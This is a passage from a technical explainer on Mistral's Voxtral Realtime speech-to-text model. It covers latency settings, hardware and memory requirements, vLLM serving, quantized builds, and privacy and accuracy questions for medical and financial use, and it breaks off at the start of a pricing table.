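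**Captions** are different because viewers notice the delay on every word. Mistral recommends a 2.4-second delay for subtitles. If the extra lag Zheng measured is the same at this setting, a word would appear about 3.1 seconds after the speaker finishes it. That may be acceptable for a broadcast, but it is awkward in a room where the audience can see the speaker.

Mistral AI also shows developers how to combine two delays. Its program sends the same audio to two sessions, one with a delay of 240 milliseconds and the other with a delay of 2,400. It displays the more accurate text from the slow session, followed by the newest words from the fast one in another colour. As the slow session catches up, its text replaces the fast text. Viewers see words early and the program can correct them later, which a single session cannot do. However, some words will change on the screen, and the model has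 to process all the audio twice.

For **dictation**, accuracy usually matters more than the delay on each word, so 960 milliseconds is worth trying. Users who press a button when they finish do not need end-of-turn detection, and the flush limits the final wait. Compared with the 480-millisecond setting, 960 adds six steps at the end, or about a quarter of a second at 40 milliseconds each. Starting can take longer than finishing, since opening a session typically took 0.66 to 1.59 seconds in the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, depending on the system. A dictation program should connect before the user starts speaking, or store the first words until the connection is ready.

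## What does it take to run the model on your own hardware?

Mistral says Voxtral Realtime needs a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 16 GB of memory. An Apple laptop with an M3 Max chip has run it at about twice the speed of speech. An older office laptop was slightly too slow for live use, even with a compressed version of the model. Nobody appears to have published a measurement on a phone.

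### How much memory and speed the model needs

Mistral stores each parameter in two bytes, so the weights take up about this much memory:

4.4 billion × 2 bytes = 8.8 GB

The file that antirez downloads is 8.9 GB, and the small difference comes from rounding the number of parameters. Mistral's repository on Hugging Face contains 17.7 GB, about twice as much, probably because it holds the weights in two formats. Downloading only one of them would save disk space.

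The model also has to keep up with the speaker. It needs 12.5 decoder steps a second, so each step can take at most 80 milliseconds. For a single speaker, the main obstacle is usually moving the weights. The decoder uses nearly all of its 3.4 billion parameters at every step, and they are far too large for the small, fast memory inside the processor, so the chip has to fetch them from main memory each time:

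- Decoder: 3.4 billion × 2 bytes × 12.5 steps = 85 GB a second
- Encoder, if it also runs every 80 milliseconds: 0.97 billion × 2 bytes × 12.5 = 24 GB a second

A computer therefore needs to read about 110 GB a second to transcribe one live speaker with the original weights. The M3 Max that antirez used can read 400 GB a second, so a decoder step takes at least 17 milliseconds. The program's measured time was 23.5 milliseconds, which is fairly close to that minimum.

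A server transcribing several speakers at once can process them in a batch, reading each weight once for all of them. Ten speakers therefore need much less than ten times the memory traffic of one, although the server still needs separate memory for each.

### Serving the model with vLLM

Mistral's model card lists 16 GB of GPU memory as the minimum. On a GPU that size, the weights leave about 7 GB free, and the key-value cache uses much of that.

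An attention layer computes two vectors for each position, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight later positions give to this one, and the value is the information they receive from it. Neither changes afterwards in a causal model, so the software can store both in a cache. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values for up to 11 minutes of earlier audio and text at every new step.

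In antirez's program, the decoder's cache takes 1.8 GB when its window of 8,192 positions is full. Each step takes about 0.22 MB, so a minute of speech takes about 165 MB. Without the window, the cache would take almost 30 GB for a three-hour meeting.

#### Two caches at different speeds

vLLM divides the memory for its caches into blocks, typically of 16 positions, and records which blocks belong to which session. It can then give a growing session another block from anywhere in memory, without reserving space for the longest possible session in advance.

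The usual version of this system assumes that each step adds the same number of positions to every cache. In Voxtral Realtime, the encoder's cache grows by 50 positions a second and the decoder's by 12.5, because the adapter merges every four encoder vectors into one. With this mismatch, ordinary block numbering would soon point to the wrong places.

*Voxtral Realtime* describes the solution, which is to make the encoder's blocks four times as large. If a decoder block holds 16 positions, an encoder block holds 64. After ten seconds of audio, the two caches look like this:

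| | Positions | Full blocks | Positions in the next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 125 | 7 blocks of 16 | 13 |
| Encoder | 500 | 7 blocks of 64 | 52 |

Both caches are now in their eighth block and have filled the same share of it. vLLM can keep counting in decoder steps and convert each slot number into four consecutive slots for the encoder. For example, slot 5 becomes slots 20 to 23. Both caches can then share one pool of memory.

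#### Keeping a session open

Most language model servers need the whole input before they start. vLLM originally did too, although it could send its output piece by piece. Engineers from Meta, Mistral and vLLM added support for live input in January 2026, according to vLLM's post on the feature.

The first piece of audio creates an "anchor request", which stays open for the whole session. Each update then adds the next 80 milliseconds of audio and the token the decoder just produced. The server computes one new decoder position and four new encoder positions, returns one token and waits for the next update. Audio that arrives while the server is busy joins a queue. An hour of speech takes 45,000 updates.

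Sending 45,000 separate requests would be less efficient, even though vLLM can reuse the cache from an earlier request that starts with the same content. vLLM might delete that cache between two requests to make room for other users. It also reuses only complete blocks, so it would often have to recompute several positions to add one. An anchor request avoids both problems because its cache stays in place.

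A session keeps its memory even when nobody is sending audio. When the engineers wrote the post, vLLM could not reclaim that memory, though they planned to improve this. An application should therefore close the session when a user leaves or mutes the microphone for a long time.

#### One connection for sound and text

A WebSocket is a connection that, unlike an ordinary web request, stays open after the first response. Both sides can send messages at any time, so the client can keep sending audio to the server while it receives text.

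In the sample program from vLLM's post, the exchange works as follows:

1. The program connects, and the server confirms the session.
2. The program names the model and signals that audio is about to start.
3. It sends the audio in small pieces, as 16-bit numbers at 16,000 a second, encoded as text characters.
4. The server returns new text in messages called `transcription.delta`.
5. The program marks the end of the audio, and the server finishes with `transcription.done`.

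The audio takes 32 KB a second. Encoding it as text adds a third, which brings the total to about 43 KB a second. That is little for a home or office network.

The sample sends a whole recording before it reads any text. This keeps the code short, but live transcription requires sending audio and receiving text at the same time. The post also lists a message name, `response.text.delta`, where its sample uses `transcription.delta`. Red Hat, a company that sells Linux and server software, published a guide two days after the model's release, and its test program uses the names from the sample.

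#### Settings and installation

Red Hat's guide also gives a complete set of server options. They limit a session to 45,000 tokens, or one hour, let vLLM use 90% of the GPU's memory, and allow up to 16 sessions at once.

A 16 GB card probably can't serve 16 long sessions. Ninety percent of its memory is 14.4 GB, and the weights leave 5.5 GB of that free. If vLLM's cache is as large as antirez's, this is enough for three speakers with full windows, or for 16 who have each talked for about two minutes. vLLM may store the cache more compactly, but it also needs room for the encoder's cache and temporary results. *Voxtral Realtime* claims "high throughput" but doesn't state how many speakers a GPU can serve, so an operator has to measure this. Kyutai's figure of 400 streams is for a smaller model running on an H100, a much larger GPU.

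The model has worked in vLLM since version 0.16.0, but vLLM's guide to running it recommends 0.20.0 or later. The server won't start without the option `--tokenizer-mode mistral`. Users should set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. Operators can save some memory by lowering the maximum session length from its default of about three hours.

A user of vLLM 0.19 reports in *Issues with Voxtral models and omni*, a thread on vLLM's forum, that the ready-made software package contained too old a copy of Transformers, a library the model needs. antirez criticised Mistral for releasing the model with vLLM support but without a simple reference program that developers could read and adapt. antirez wrote one in Python, along with the faster version in C.

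### Faults in long sessions

vLLM's guide warns that long sessions can hang or crash. It links the problem to two reports in the project's list of faults. Number 39996 concerns eviction of the encoder's cache, which means that the server deletes stored data to free memory. Number 38233 concerns encoding audio from several sessions. The guide advises operators to restart sessions from time to time.

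vLLM has dealt with at least part of the problem. The model needs new sound at every step, and the sound can be missing because of cache eviction, an empty message or a user who disconnects. According to vLLM's code documentation, the server now substitutes zeros for the missing sound "instead of crashing the engine", so the other sessions can continue.

This should prevent one common kind of crash, but the affected session still loses some audio and may miss a word. The documentation does not link the change to either fault number, and substituting zeros may not help a session that hangs, so it is unclear whether the two faults are fully fixed. Restarting is still sensible.

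After a restart, the new session does not have the previous 11 minutes of text, so the model may start spelling a name differently. It is best to restart during a pause, and to open the new session before closing the old one. Anyone who plans to transcribe three-hour meetings should first run a three-hour test with as many simultaneous users as they expect.

Long sessions are also a weak point in antirez's C program. It restarts its decoder when the cache overflows or when no text has appeared for too long, and antirez describes these restarts as normal in long continuous streams. According to the project's page, the program needs more testing on very long recordings.

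### Running it on a laptop

antirez, whose real name is Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote the C version to run without vLLM or other large software packages. These are the timings on an Apple M3 Max with 128 GB of memory:

| Task | GPU | Processor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding 3.6 seconds of audio | 0.28 s | about 8 s |
| Processing the initial input | 0.25 s | about 1.2 s |
| One decoder step, short recording | 23.5 ms | 335 ms |

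On a 60-second recording, the average decoder step on the GPU took longer, at 31.6 milliseconds. The 760 steps took 24 seconds and the encoder took another 2.9, for a total of about 27 seconds. That is 2.2 times faster than real time, which is still comfortable for live use. antirez gives a speed of about 2.5 times real time, but that counts only the decoder.

The processor alone is much too slow for live transcription. Each second of speech needs 12.5 steps of 335 milliseconds, or 4.2 seconds, and the encoder adds about 2.2 seconds. A minute of speech would take more than six minutes. Much of this delay occurs because the program repeatedly converts the weights from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers as it uses them, so better software could run the model faster on the same processor.

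The GPU version needs about 10.4 GB for the weights, the full cache and working memory. The processor and GPU share memory on Apple's laptops, so a 16 GB laptop would have less than 6 GB left for the operating system and other programs. That may be enough, but antirez's timings come from a machine with 128 GB.

The model may also become too slow in a long session. Each step uses the whole cache, so steps take longer until the window is full after 11 minutes. The average step took 8.1 milliseconds longer in a recording of about 760 steps than in one of about 15. If the time kept rising at that rate, a step would exceed the 80-millisecond limit after about three and a half minutes. Two measurements are too few for a reliable projection, and the increase may have another cause, but the possible slowdown is a good reason to test with a long recording.

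When the program falls behind during live microphone use, it prints a warning and skips audio to catch up, so the transcript loses words. It also removes silence from the microphone signal to reduce computation. Accuracy could drop if the program mistakes quiet speech for silence, as happened to Whisper in the test with whispered recordings.

#### Why very short processing intervals waste computation

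By default, the C program collects two seconds of audio before it runs the encoder. Users can change this interval with the `-I` option. This interval adds to the target delay.

With a two-second interval, a sound waits one second on average before the encoder receives it. The 480-millisecond target delay raises the average wait to about 1.5 seconds before the model can start writing a word, even on a fast computer. Someone who tries the program with its default settings might wrongly conclude that the model itself is slow.

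An interval of 0.1 seconds would almost remove this wait, but each run of the encoder has a fixed overhead, which antirez puts at about 50 milliseconds. The GPU has to read the encoder's weights and start hundreds of small operations, whether it processes a tenth of a second of audio or several seconds. On the 60-second recording, the encoder took 2.9 seconds when it received all the audio at once and 15.8 seconds with an interval of 0.1 seconds.

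The 12.9-second difference over 600 runs is about 21 milliseconds per run, so the fixed overhead seems to have been below 50 milliseconds in this test. Even so, the encoder did more than five times the work for the same transcript. Adding the decoder's 24 seconds brings the total to about 40 seconds of computing for a minute of speech. An M3 Max can still keep up, but it uses more power and has less time to spare, and a slower machine would fall behind.

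antirez recommends one to two seconds for live use and advises against less than 0.5. At 0.5 seconds, the average added wait is 250 milliseconds, which is a reasonable compromise for captions but still long for a voice agent. vLLM avoids this choice by processing each 80-millisecond frame as it arrives, and its design can spread some of the cost over several speakers.

### Smaller versions

Quantization makes the model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits. This also makes the model faster on many machines, because each step reads less data.

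In TrevorJS, in *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime Q4 GGUF*, each weight takes four bits, which allow only 16 different values. To make the most of them, the format divides the weights into groups of 32 and gives each group its own scale. If the scale is 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.43 becomes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. A group takes 16 bytes for the weights and two for the scale:

4.4 billion ÷ 32 × 18 bytes = 2.5 GB

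#### What four bits cost in accuracy

TrevorJS measured a word error rate of 8.49% on the English part of FLEURS, 73% higher than the 4.90% that Mistral reports for the original model. It is also higher than the 6.46% that Mistral reports for the original at a delay of 160 milliseconds.

Compression may not explain all of the difference. TrevorJS also wrote new software to run the model and may have standardised the texts differently from Mistral before scoring them. Running the original weights through the same software and scoring would separate these effects, but the page doesn't report this test. It also has no figures for the other 12 languages. The safest conclusion is that this version makes noticeably more errors in English, and users should test it on their own language before adopting it.

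#### Speed on a desktop, a laptop and in a browser

The choice of program can matter as much as the choice of computer. TrevorJS timed the transcription of a 16-second recording on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers. The four-bit version took 6.6 seconds. The original weights took 24.6 seconds in the same software, which is too slow for live use. At 4.6 tokens a second, the software was reading only about 31 GB of decoder weights a second. The original weights ran easily on a laptop in antirez's program.

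The page lists 703 MB of memory for the four-bit version, but the weights alone take 2.5 GB. The 703 MB figure probably leaves out memory used by the GPU, so it isn't a reliable guide to whether the model fits on a device.

TrevorJS also made a version that runs inside a web browser. It is written in Rust and uses WebGPU, a standard that gives web pages access to the computer's GPU. Browsers limit how much memory a page can claim at once, so the weights come in five files of at most 512 MB each. On that machine, this version took about 225 seconds to transcribe the same 16-second recording, or 14 times the length of the audio, which is far too slow for live transcription.

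Handy tested an eight-bit version of 4.73 GB on a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 4750U, an older chip for office machines. It ran at 0.9 times real-time speed on the GPU, slightly too slow for live speech, and at 0.6 times on the processor. With a four-bit version, the laptop would have about half as much data to read and might be fast enough, but Handy's page does not include one.

Converting all these results to the time needed for one minute of speech makes them easier to compare:

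| Tester | Computer | Weights | Time for one minute of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrevorJS | DGX Spark | 4-bit | 25 s |
| antirez | M3 Max, GPU | 16-bit | 27 s |
| Handy | Ryzen 4750U, GPU | 8-bit | 67 s |
| TrevorJS | DGX Spark | 16-bit | 93 s |
| Handy | Ryzen 4750U, processor | 8-bit | 100 s |
| antirez | M3 Max, processor | 16-bit | about 380 s |
| TrevorJS | DGX Spark, browser | 4-bit | about 850 s |

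Anything above 60 seconds is too slow for live transcription. A result slightly below 60 would also be risky, because these tests used recordings, and the encoder has to process live audio in small pieces, which is less efficient.

#### Compressed versions for data-centre GPUs

Entrants in the Resilient AI Challenge compress models to save energy. *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime, FP8 dynamic (Round 2)* is an entry that uses FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Its developer also tried MXFP8, which compressed the weights further, but the GPU took longer to compute with them. This used more energy than the smaller weights saved, so the developer submitted the FP8 version.

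That result is useful beyond the competition because it shows that a smaller file does not always make a model cheaper or faster to run. The GPU also needs an efficient way to calculate with the format.

Another FP8 entry targets Nvidia's L4, a data-centre GPU that can multiply FP8 numbers directly. The scale for each output channel is its largest weight divided by 448, the largest number this form of FP8 can represent. The server also converts the values passing between layers to FP8 while the model runs. The method needs no further training. Both entries are more relevant to people running servers than to those with laptops.

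### Does it fit on a phone or a smartwatch?

A heavily compressed version could fit on a phone with plenty of memory, but the model is too large for a typical smartwatch. Mistral describes it as "optimized for on-device deployment, requiring minimal hardware resources" and gives a speed of more than 12.5 tokens a second, which is the minimum for live transcription. The ONNX version's page repeats both claims. vLLM's guide gives the same speed for a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, which is modest for a server but far more than a phone has available for one app.

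Memory is the first limit on phones, many of which have 8 to 12 GB. The original weights would not fit in 8 GB, and on a 12 GB phone they would leave only about 3 GB for the cache, the operating system and everything else. The eight-bit version would leave little room for other apps. The four-bit version needs 2.5 GB plus its cache, which a 12 GB phone could probably provide.

Speed is harder to judge. With four-bit weights, the encoder and decoder together would read about 31 GB from memory each second. The fastest phones can reach that rate in theory, but they would have to sustain it for as long as someone was speaking. Phones slow down when they get hot, so one that keeps up in a 30-second demonstration may not keep up with an hour-long lecture.

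Smartwatches usually have only 1 or 2 GB of memory. With 2 GB, each of the model's 4.4 billion parameters could take up at most about 3.6 bits, even if the watch had no other software. A watch could still record speech and send it to a phone or server that runs the model.

Developers have prepared several versions for personal devices, though this alone says little about how well they work:

- **Apple computers:** mlx-community's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime* is a 16-bit version for Apple's MLX software, and its page links to a smaller four-bit one. vr000m's response time also came from a local MLX program, but it does not show how long the computer can keep up.
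- **ONNX:** This format lets many different programs and devices run the same model. The ONNX version's page repeats Mistral's general claim about speed, which is no substitute for a test on a particular phone.
- **ExecuTorch:** This is software from Meta for running models on phones and other small devices, so it is the most direct route to a phone app. There appears to be no published measurement of Voxtral Realtime's speed or accuracy with it on a phone.

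Battery use is also unknown. A convincing phone test would report the exact device, the size of the weights, the word error rate, the delay and the battery drain over at least half an hour of continuous speech. Until someone publishes one, a developer planning a phone app should treat live transcription with this model as experimental and have another recogniser ready.

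## Does local processing make it suitable for medicine, finance and government?

Running Voxtral Realtime locally keeps speech away from outside companies, which removes one serious privacy risk. Organisations that use it still have to get consent, protect the transcript and catch errors. Catching errors is the hardest of these, because the model often gets drug names wrong.

### Mistral's argument

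In its launch announcement, Mistral AI recommends running the model on local devices for "privacy-first applications". Pierre Stock told VentureBeat in February 2026 that people want their voice and its transcription to stay close to them, and that a model with 4 billion parameters is small enough to allow that. VentureBeat gave medical consultations, financial advice and legal depositions as examples of speech that companies hesitate to send elsewhere.

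The core of the argument is sound, because an outside service cannot leak or misuse audio it never received. The customer also doesn't have to trust the service's promises about where the audio goes, which can be hard to check. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency had only the vendors' word that the data stayed in Canada, and 11 of the 20 had not submitted an independent security report or certificate.

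However, the argument applies only to people who run the model themselves. Anyone who uses it through Mistral's API sends their audio to an outside company.

### Who is responsible under HIPAA and GDPR?

HIPAA, the US law on health information, applies to most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and to their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A cloud provider is a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic patient data on a hospital's behalf, according to US health department guidance quoted by the law firm Mintz in *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016).

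The hospital and the provider must then sign a business associate agreement. According to Hunton, another law firm, this contract sets out how the provider may use the data and requires the provider to protect it. Encrypting the data does not remove the duty to sign, because the department considers a provider without the encryption key to be a business associate still (quoted in ZwillGen, 2016).

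GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies even to a doctor whose laptop never goes online, because recording, storing or reading any personal data counts as processing. The "controller" decides why and how to process the data. Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and any "processor" that handles the data on its behalf. Article 9 gives health data special protection, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes such data on a large scale.

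A company that only supplies software and never receives patient data is neither a business associate nor a processor. This is the main legal benefit of downloading the weights.

### One consultation, three set-ups

Suppose a patient describes chest pain and lists the medicines they take, while Voxtral Realtime transcribes the conversation. The hospital could run the model in three ways:

| | Mistral's API | Hospital's own server | Doctor's laptop |
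|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the audio | Mistral and its service providers | The hospital's IT staff | The doctor |
| Where the audio is | On Mistral's servers, by default for 30 days | In the server's memory, and on disk if the software saves it | In the laptop's memory, and on disk if the software saves it |
| Mistral's role | Processor (EU) or business associate (US) | None | None |
| Contracts about the data | One with Mistral | One with any outside firm that hosts or maintains the server | Usually none |
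| Extra work for the hospital | Checking Mistral's terms and the location of its servers | Controlling access, installing updates and deleting logs | Encrypting and managing every laptop |

In all three cases, the hospital has to inform the patient, protect the finished transcript and make sure that the medical record is correct.

#### Mistral's API

By default, Mistral keeps the input and output of most API requests for 30 days to monitor abuse, according to Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025). For transcription, these are the audio and the text. Mistral does not train its models on data from the paid API. The policy does not cover business use, where Mistral acts as a data processor, so a hospital should check whether its data processing agreement sets the same 30-day limit.

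Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral keeps the audio and text only as long as it needs them to produce the output. They must give a legitimate reason, and Mistral may refuse. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* lists `/v1/audio/transcriptions` among the services covered, and the launch announcement gives the same address for Voxtral Realtime. The list has no separate entry for live connections, so a hospital should get written confirmation that these are covered.

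Customers could easily miss two exceptions to zero data retention. It does not apply to models in Public Preview. In October 2026, KIberblick, a German site about AI, reported that both of Mistral's new Voxtral 3 models for recordings had that status. Zero data retention is also unavailable on any subscription plan for Le Chat, Mistral's chat application, according to Mistral AI. A doctor who uploads a recording there does not get the protection that the hospital arranged for its use of the API.

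Choosing a French company does not guarantee that the audio stays in Europe. KIberblick found that Mistral's standard address, `api.mistral.ai`, has no fixed location. Customers who want their audio processed in the EU have to use `api.eu.mistral.ai`, and even then Mistral may process access keys, billing data and usage statistics elsewhere.

#### The hospital's own server

If a hospital runs the model on its own server, it sends the audio over its internal network and Mistral receives nothing. The hospital is then responsible for the security work that Mistral would otherwise do.

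In its announcement, Mistral offers "secure on-premise or private cloud setups", but a private cloud often runs on machines owned by a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. That company is then a business associate under HIPAA, even if it can't read the data, so the hospital has replaced one outside company with another. This can still be worthwhile, because many hospitals already have a suitable contract with their cloud provider.

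#### The doctor's laptop

Running the model on a laptop involves the fewest people. Mistral does not receive the audio, though it may know who downloaded the model, since its privacy policy covers collecting usernames and email addresses from Hugging Face.

When the model runs on a doctor's laptop, the risk moves to the laptop. Someone could steal it, a malicious program could read the transcript, or a backup program could copy the file to the cloud without the doctor noticing. A hospital can protect one server more easily than hundreds of laptops, and many office laptops are too slow for the model. For most hospitals, their own server is therefore a better choice. A laptop suits a doctor who works alone or visits patients at home.

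### What can "GDPR and HIPAA-compliant" mean?

Mistral claims that both models "support GDPR and HIPAA-compliant deployments". This is reasonable if it means that a hospital can build a lawful system around them. But installing the model doesn't make the hospital compliant, because both laws regulate what organisations do with data. The law firm Crowell stresses in *The Office of Civil Rights Issues Demanding HIPAA Guidance* (2016) that the US regulator expects security risk assessments tailored to each organisation.

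Running speech recognition locally does not secure the rest of the system. In a September 2024 breach at an Ontario hospital, a former staff member's unapproved AI tool recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. Running the speech recognition on a laptop would not have prevented this, because the tool would still have sent out the notes.

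Transcripts are also easier to leak than recordings. An hour of uncompressed audio, in the format the model receives, is about 115 MB. A transcript of that hour is roughly 60 KB, small enough to email, and is easy to search for a name or diagnosis.

### Consent and keeping the recording

People may object to being recorded even if the audio is processed locally. HIPAA generally lets doctors use patient data for treatment without consent, but some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. KIberblick advises German companies to get every participant's consent before sending meeting audio to an API, and to involve their data protection officer.

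OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, uses an AI scribe from Epic, a maker of medical record software. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) gives an example of how OLVG's cardiologists ask for consent. The doctor asks the patient whether the computer may listen so that the doctor does not have to type. The question is short and clear, but it leaves out that the system keeps the audio for a week.

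Other people's speech may also end up in the transcript. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported that their AI scribes picked up relatives, interpreters and staff. In one case, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included it in the draft.

Deleting the audio immediately protects privacy, but nobody can replay a doubtful word. Keeping it for a few days is a reasonable compromise if doctors check their notes promptly. Financial firms often have less choice. The EU's MiFID II rules require investment firms to record calls about client orders and keep the recordings for at least five years, so these firms need secure storage wherever the transcription happens.

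### How well does it transcribe medical speech?

There is a published test of Voxtral Realtime on medical conversations. Omi's *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* compares 42 systems on 55 simulated consultations with British family doctors. Besides the ordinary word error rate, Omi calculated separate rates for medical terms and for drug names:

| Model | All words | Medical terms | Drug names |
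|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, cloud only) | 8.35% | 2.65% | 3.1% |
| VibeVoice-ASR 9B (Microsoft, open weights) | 8.34% | 3.16% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (Alibaba, open weights) | 9.00% | 4.40% | 8.6% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 11.64% | 5.36% | 12.1% |
| **Voxtral Realtime** | 11.89% | 5.39% | 11.8% |
| Whisper large-v3, run by Groq | 11.93% | 5.97% | 13.6% |
| Nemotron Streaming (Nvidia, open weights) | 11.06% | 8.97% | 22.6% |

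Voxtral Realtime came 17th on medical terms, almost level with V2, so live transcription cost it very little accuracy here. But an error rate of 11.8% means that it got about one drug name in eight wrong. If a consultation mentions five drugs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.118)⁵ = 47%

The table also shows that the ordinary error rate is a poor guide to medical accuracy. Nemotron has a lower error rate than Voxtral Realtime across all words but makes nearly twice as many errors on drug names.

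The test has some limits. The patients were role-players, Omi's list has only 179 medical terms, and the page does not give the delay setting. Omi also removed two of the original 57 recordings because several models invented large amounts of text when transcribing them, so the results may be too favourable. Omi is developing its own on-device scribe, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to favour or penalise Mistral.

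Stock told VentureBeat that context biasing can handle medical jargon, but only V2 has the feature, so it does not help with live transcription. A hospital would have to train Voxtral Realtime further on drug names instead.

#### How dangerous are the mistakes?

Appen, which sells training data, tested seven commercial speech recognition services on 90.5 hours of dictation by real doctors for its *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026). Voxtral was not among them. The best service correctly captured 83% of the medical details and the worst 67%.

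Appen also reviewed 6,425 near misses, wrong terms that were close to the right ones, and rated 191 as potentially fatal. All seven services wrote "hypernatremia" (too much sodium in the blood) instead of "hyponatremia" (too little). Three changed 10 units of the insulin Lantus to 18. These errors are hard to notice because the sentence still makes sense. The Amsterdam cardiologists' scribe made a more obvious error when it turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care".

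Errors in small words can matter as much as errors in drug names. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (*WER is Unaware*, 2025) asked two clinicians to rate how much errors in 298 patient statements changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The ratings had little relation to the word error rate. Transcribing "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding" gets only one word wrong but reverses the meaning.

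Background noise makes such errors more likely. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper large-v3 and had a language model write structured notes. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54%, but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, from 13.6%. With other people talking in the background, at least two thirds of the notes were unsafe. In one example, a patient's ability to climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" became "three or four steps". Voxtral Realtime may do no better, since it made more errors than Whisper in Mistral's test on noisy speech.

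#### Would a cloud service or a medical model be safer?

A specialised cloud service is not always much better than a local model. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) compares speech recognisers for a local system that documents breast cancer team meetings. Whisper large-v3, which can run locally, preserved 56% of the clinical phrases, compared with 59% for Amazon's medical transcription service. WhisperX, a modified Whisper that can also run locally, preserved 60%, although its word error rate was higher than either of the others.

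Medical models have their own weaknesses. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) describes a documentation system that runs entirely on the clinician's device and uses the recogniser MedASR because it had the best clinical accuracy of the models tested. In Omi's test, Google's MedASR, presumably the same model, had an error rate of 49.66% on medical terms. Omi says this is because Google built it for one person dictating, not for conversations.

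A hospital should therefore test Voxtral Realtime on its own kind of speech. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) provides an open-source scoring tool with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The tool scores transcripts without a cloud service, so the test can stay inside the hospital too. Hospitals that plan to use a compressed version should test that version, because Omi found that heavy compression badly damaged VibeVoice's accuracy on drug names.

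#### Can doctors catch the errors?

In Ontario's procurement tests, 12 of the 20 approved AI scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information. One note reported "no masses found", although nobody in the recording discussed masses. The tests measured finished notes, so some errors probably came from the language models that wrote the notes.

According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objected that the audit had tested scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The first objection is fair, but Appen found dangerous drug errors in services from September 2026. The second depends on how carefully doctors read the notes. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the auditor recommended adding this step.

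Meijer and de Jong found it unsafe to skim AI drafts, as specialists often do with a junior doctor's notes, so they now read every line. Even so, documentation time per visit fell by about 30% in their clinic's first evaluation.

Live transcription could make checking easier, because the doctor can see a wrong drug name while the patient is still there to correct it. But the doctor then has to watch the screen, and one of the main benefits in Amsterdam was more eye contact with patients.

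Voxtral Realtime does not provide speaker labels, which also makes checking harder. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes an AI scribe that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. With an unlabelled transcript, the doctor, or a language model writing the note, would have to work out who had the transplant.

### How well does it transcribe financial speech?

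Mistral tested the model on company earnings calls, where managers present their results to investors. The error rates in *Voxtral Realtime* vary widely between collections:

| Collection | 480 ms | 2,400 ms | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPGISpeech, short clips | 1.96% | 2.11% | 1.74% |
| Earnings-22, short clips | 11.71% | 10.80% | 10.67% |
| Earnings-21, ten-minute pieces | 10.46% | 9.52% | 9.81% |
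| Earnings-22, ten-minute pieces | 12.46% | 11.31% | 11.69% |

A bank that saw only the SPGISpeech figure would expect far too much accuracy. Earnings-22 has speakers from 27 countries, and their accents may account for part of the gap between the two results. The Earnings-22 reference transcripts also contain mistakes, so some of the errors may not be the model's. None of these figures measures how often the model gets an amount wrong, such as transcribing "fifteen million" as "fifty million".

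Invented text is another risk. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 difficult clips from Earnings-22 and mark text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers in the study produced such text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. Whisper large-v3 did so in about 24%. These rates are much higher than in normal use because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Whisper's 858 faulty clips are 1.5% of all 57,390 segments in the collection, which is a rough minimum for its overall rate.

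Much of the invented text was harmless, such as "thank you" or "okay". But a language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as seriously changing the meaning.

Barański and colleagues did not test Voxtral Realtime. Stock told VentureBeat that Mistral had worked on its data and training to make the models less prone to problems such as inventing text from background noise, but neither he nor the Voxtral Realtime paper gives a rate for such errors. A bank should therefore keep the recording and check any figure or instruction in the transcript against it before acting.

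### Evidence of use in these sectors

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it gives the military access to Mistral's AI models and requires them to run on French-controlled infrastructure. This shows that a government customer values the kind of control Mistral offers. But the agreement covers Mistral's models in general and predates Voxtral Realtime's release, so it isn't evidence that the armed forces use that model.

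Hospitals do not always require transcription to run locally. Doctors at the Amsterdam hospital record consultations on a phone, which uploads the recording afterwards. A hospital, bank or ministry considering Voxtral Realtime should ask Mistral for a customer in its own sector that uses this particular model, and ask that customer how often staff have to correct the transcripts.

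## What does it cost, and what does the licence allow?

Mistral charges $0.006 per minute of audio, or $0.36 an hour, to use Voxtral Realtime through its API. The weights are free to download and the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, so people who run the model themselves pay only for the computer and its upkeep. The API costs less than a rented GPU for a single speaker, but with several speakers at once, the cheaper option depends mostly on how many hours the GPU is idle.

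### What the API charges for

| Use | Audio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A support call | 10 minutes | $0.06 |
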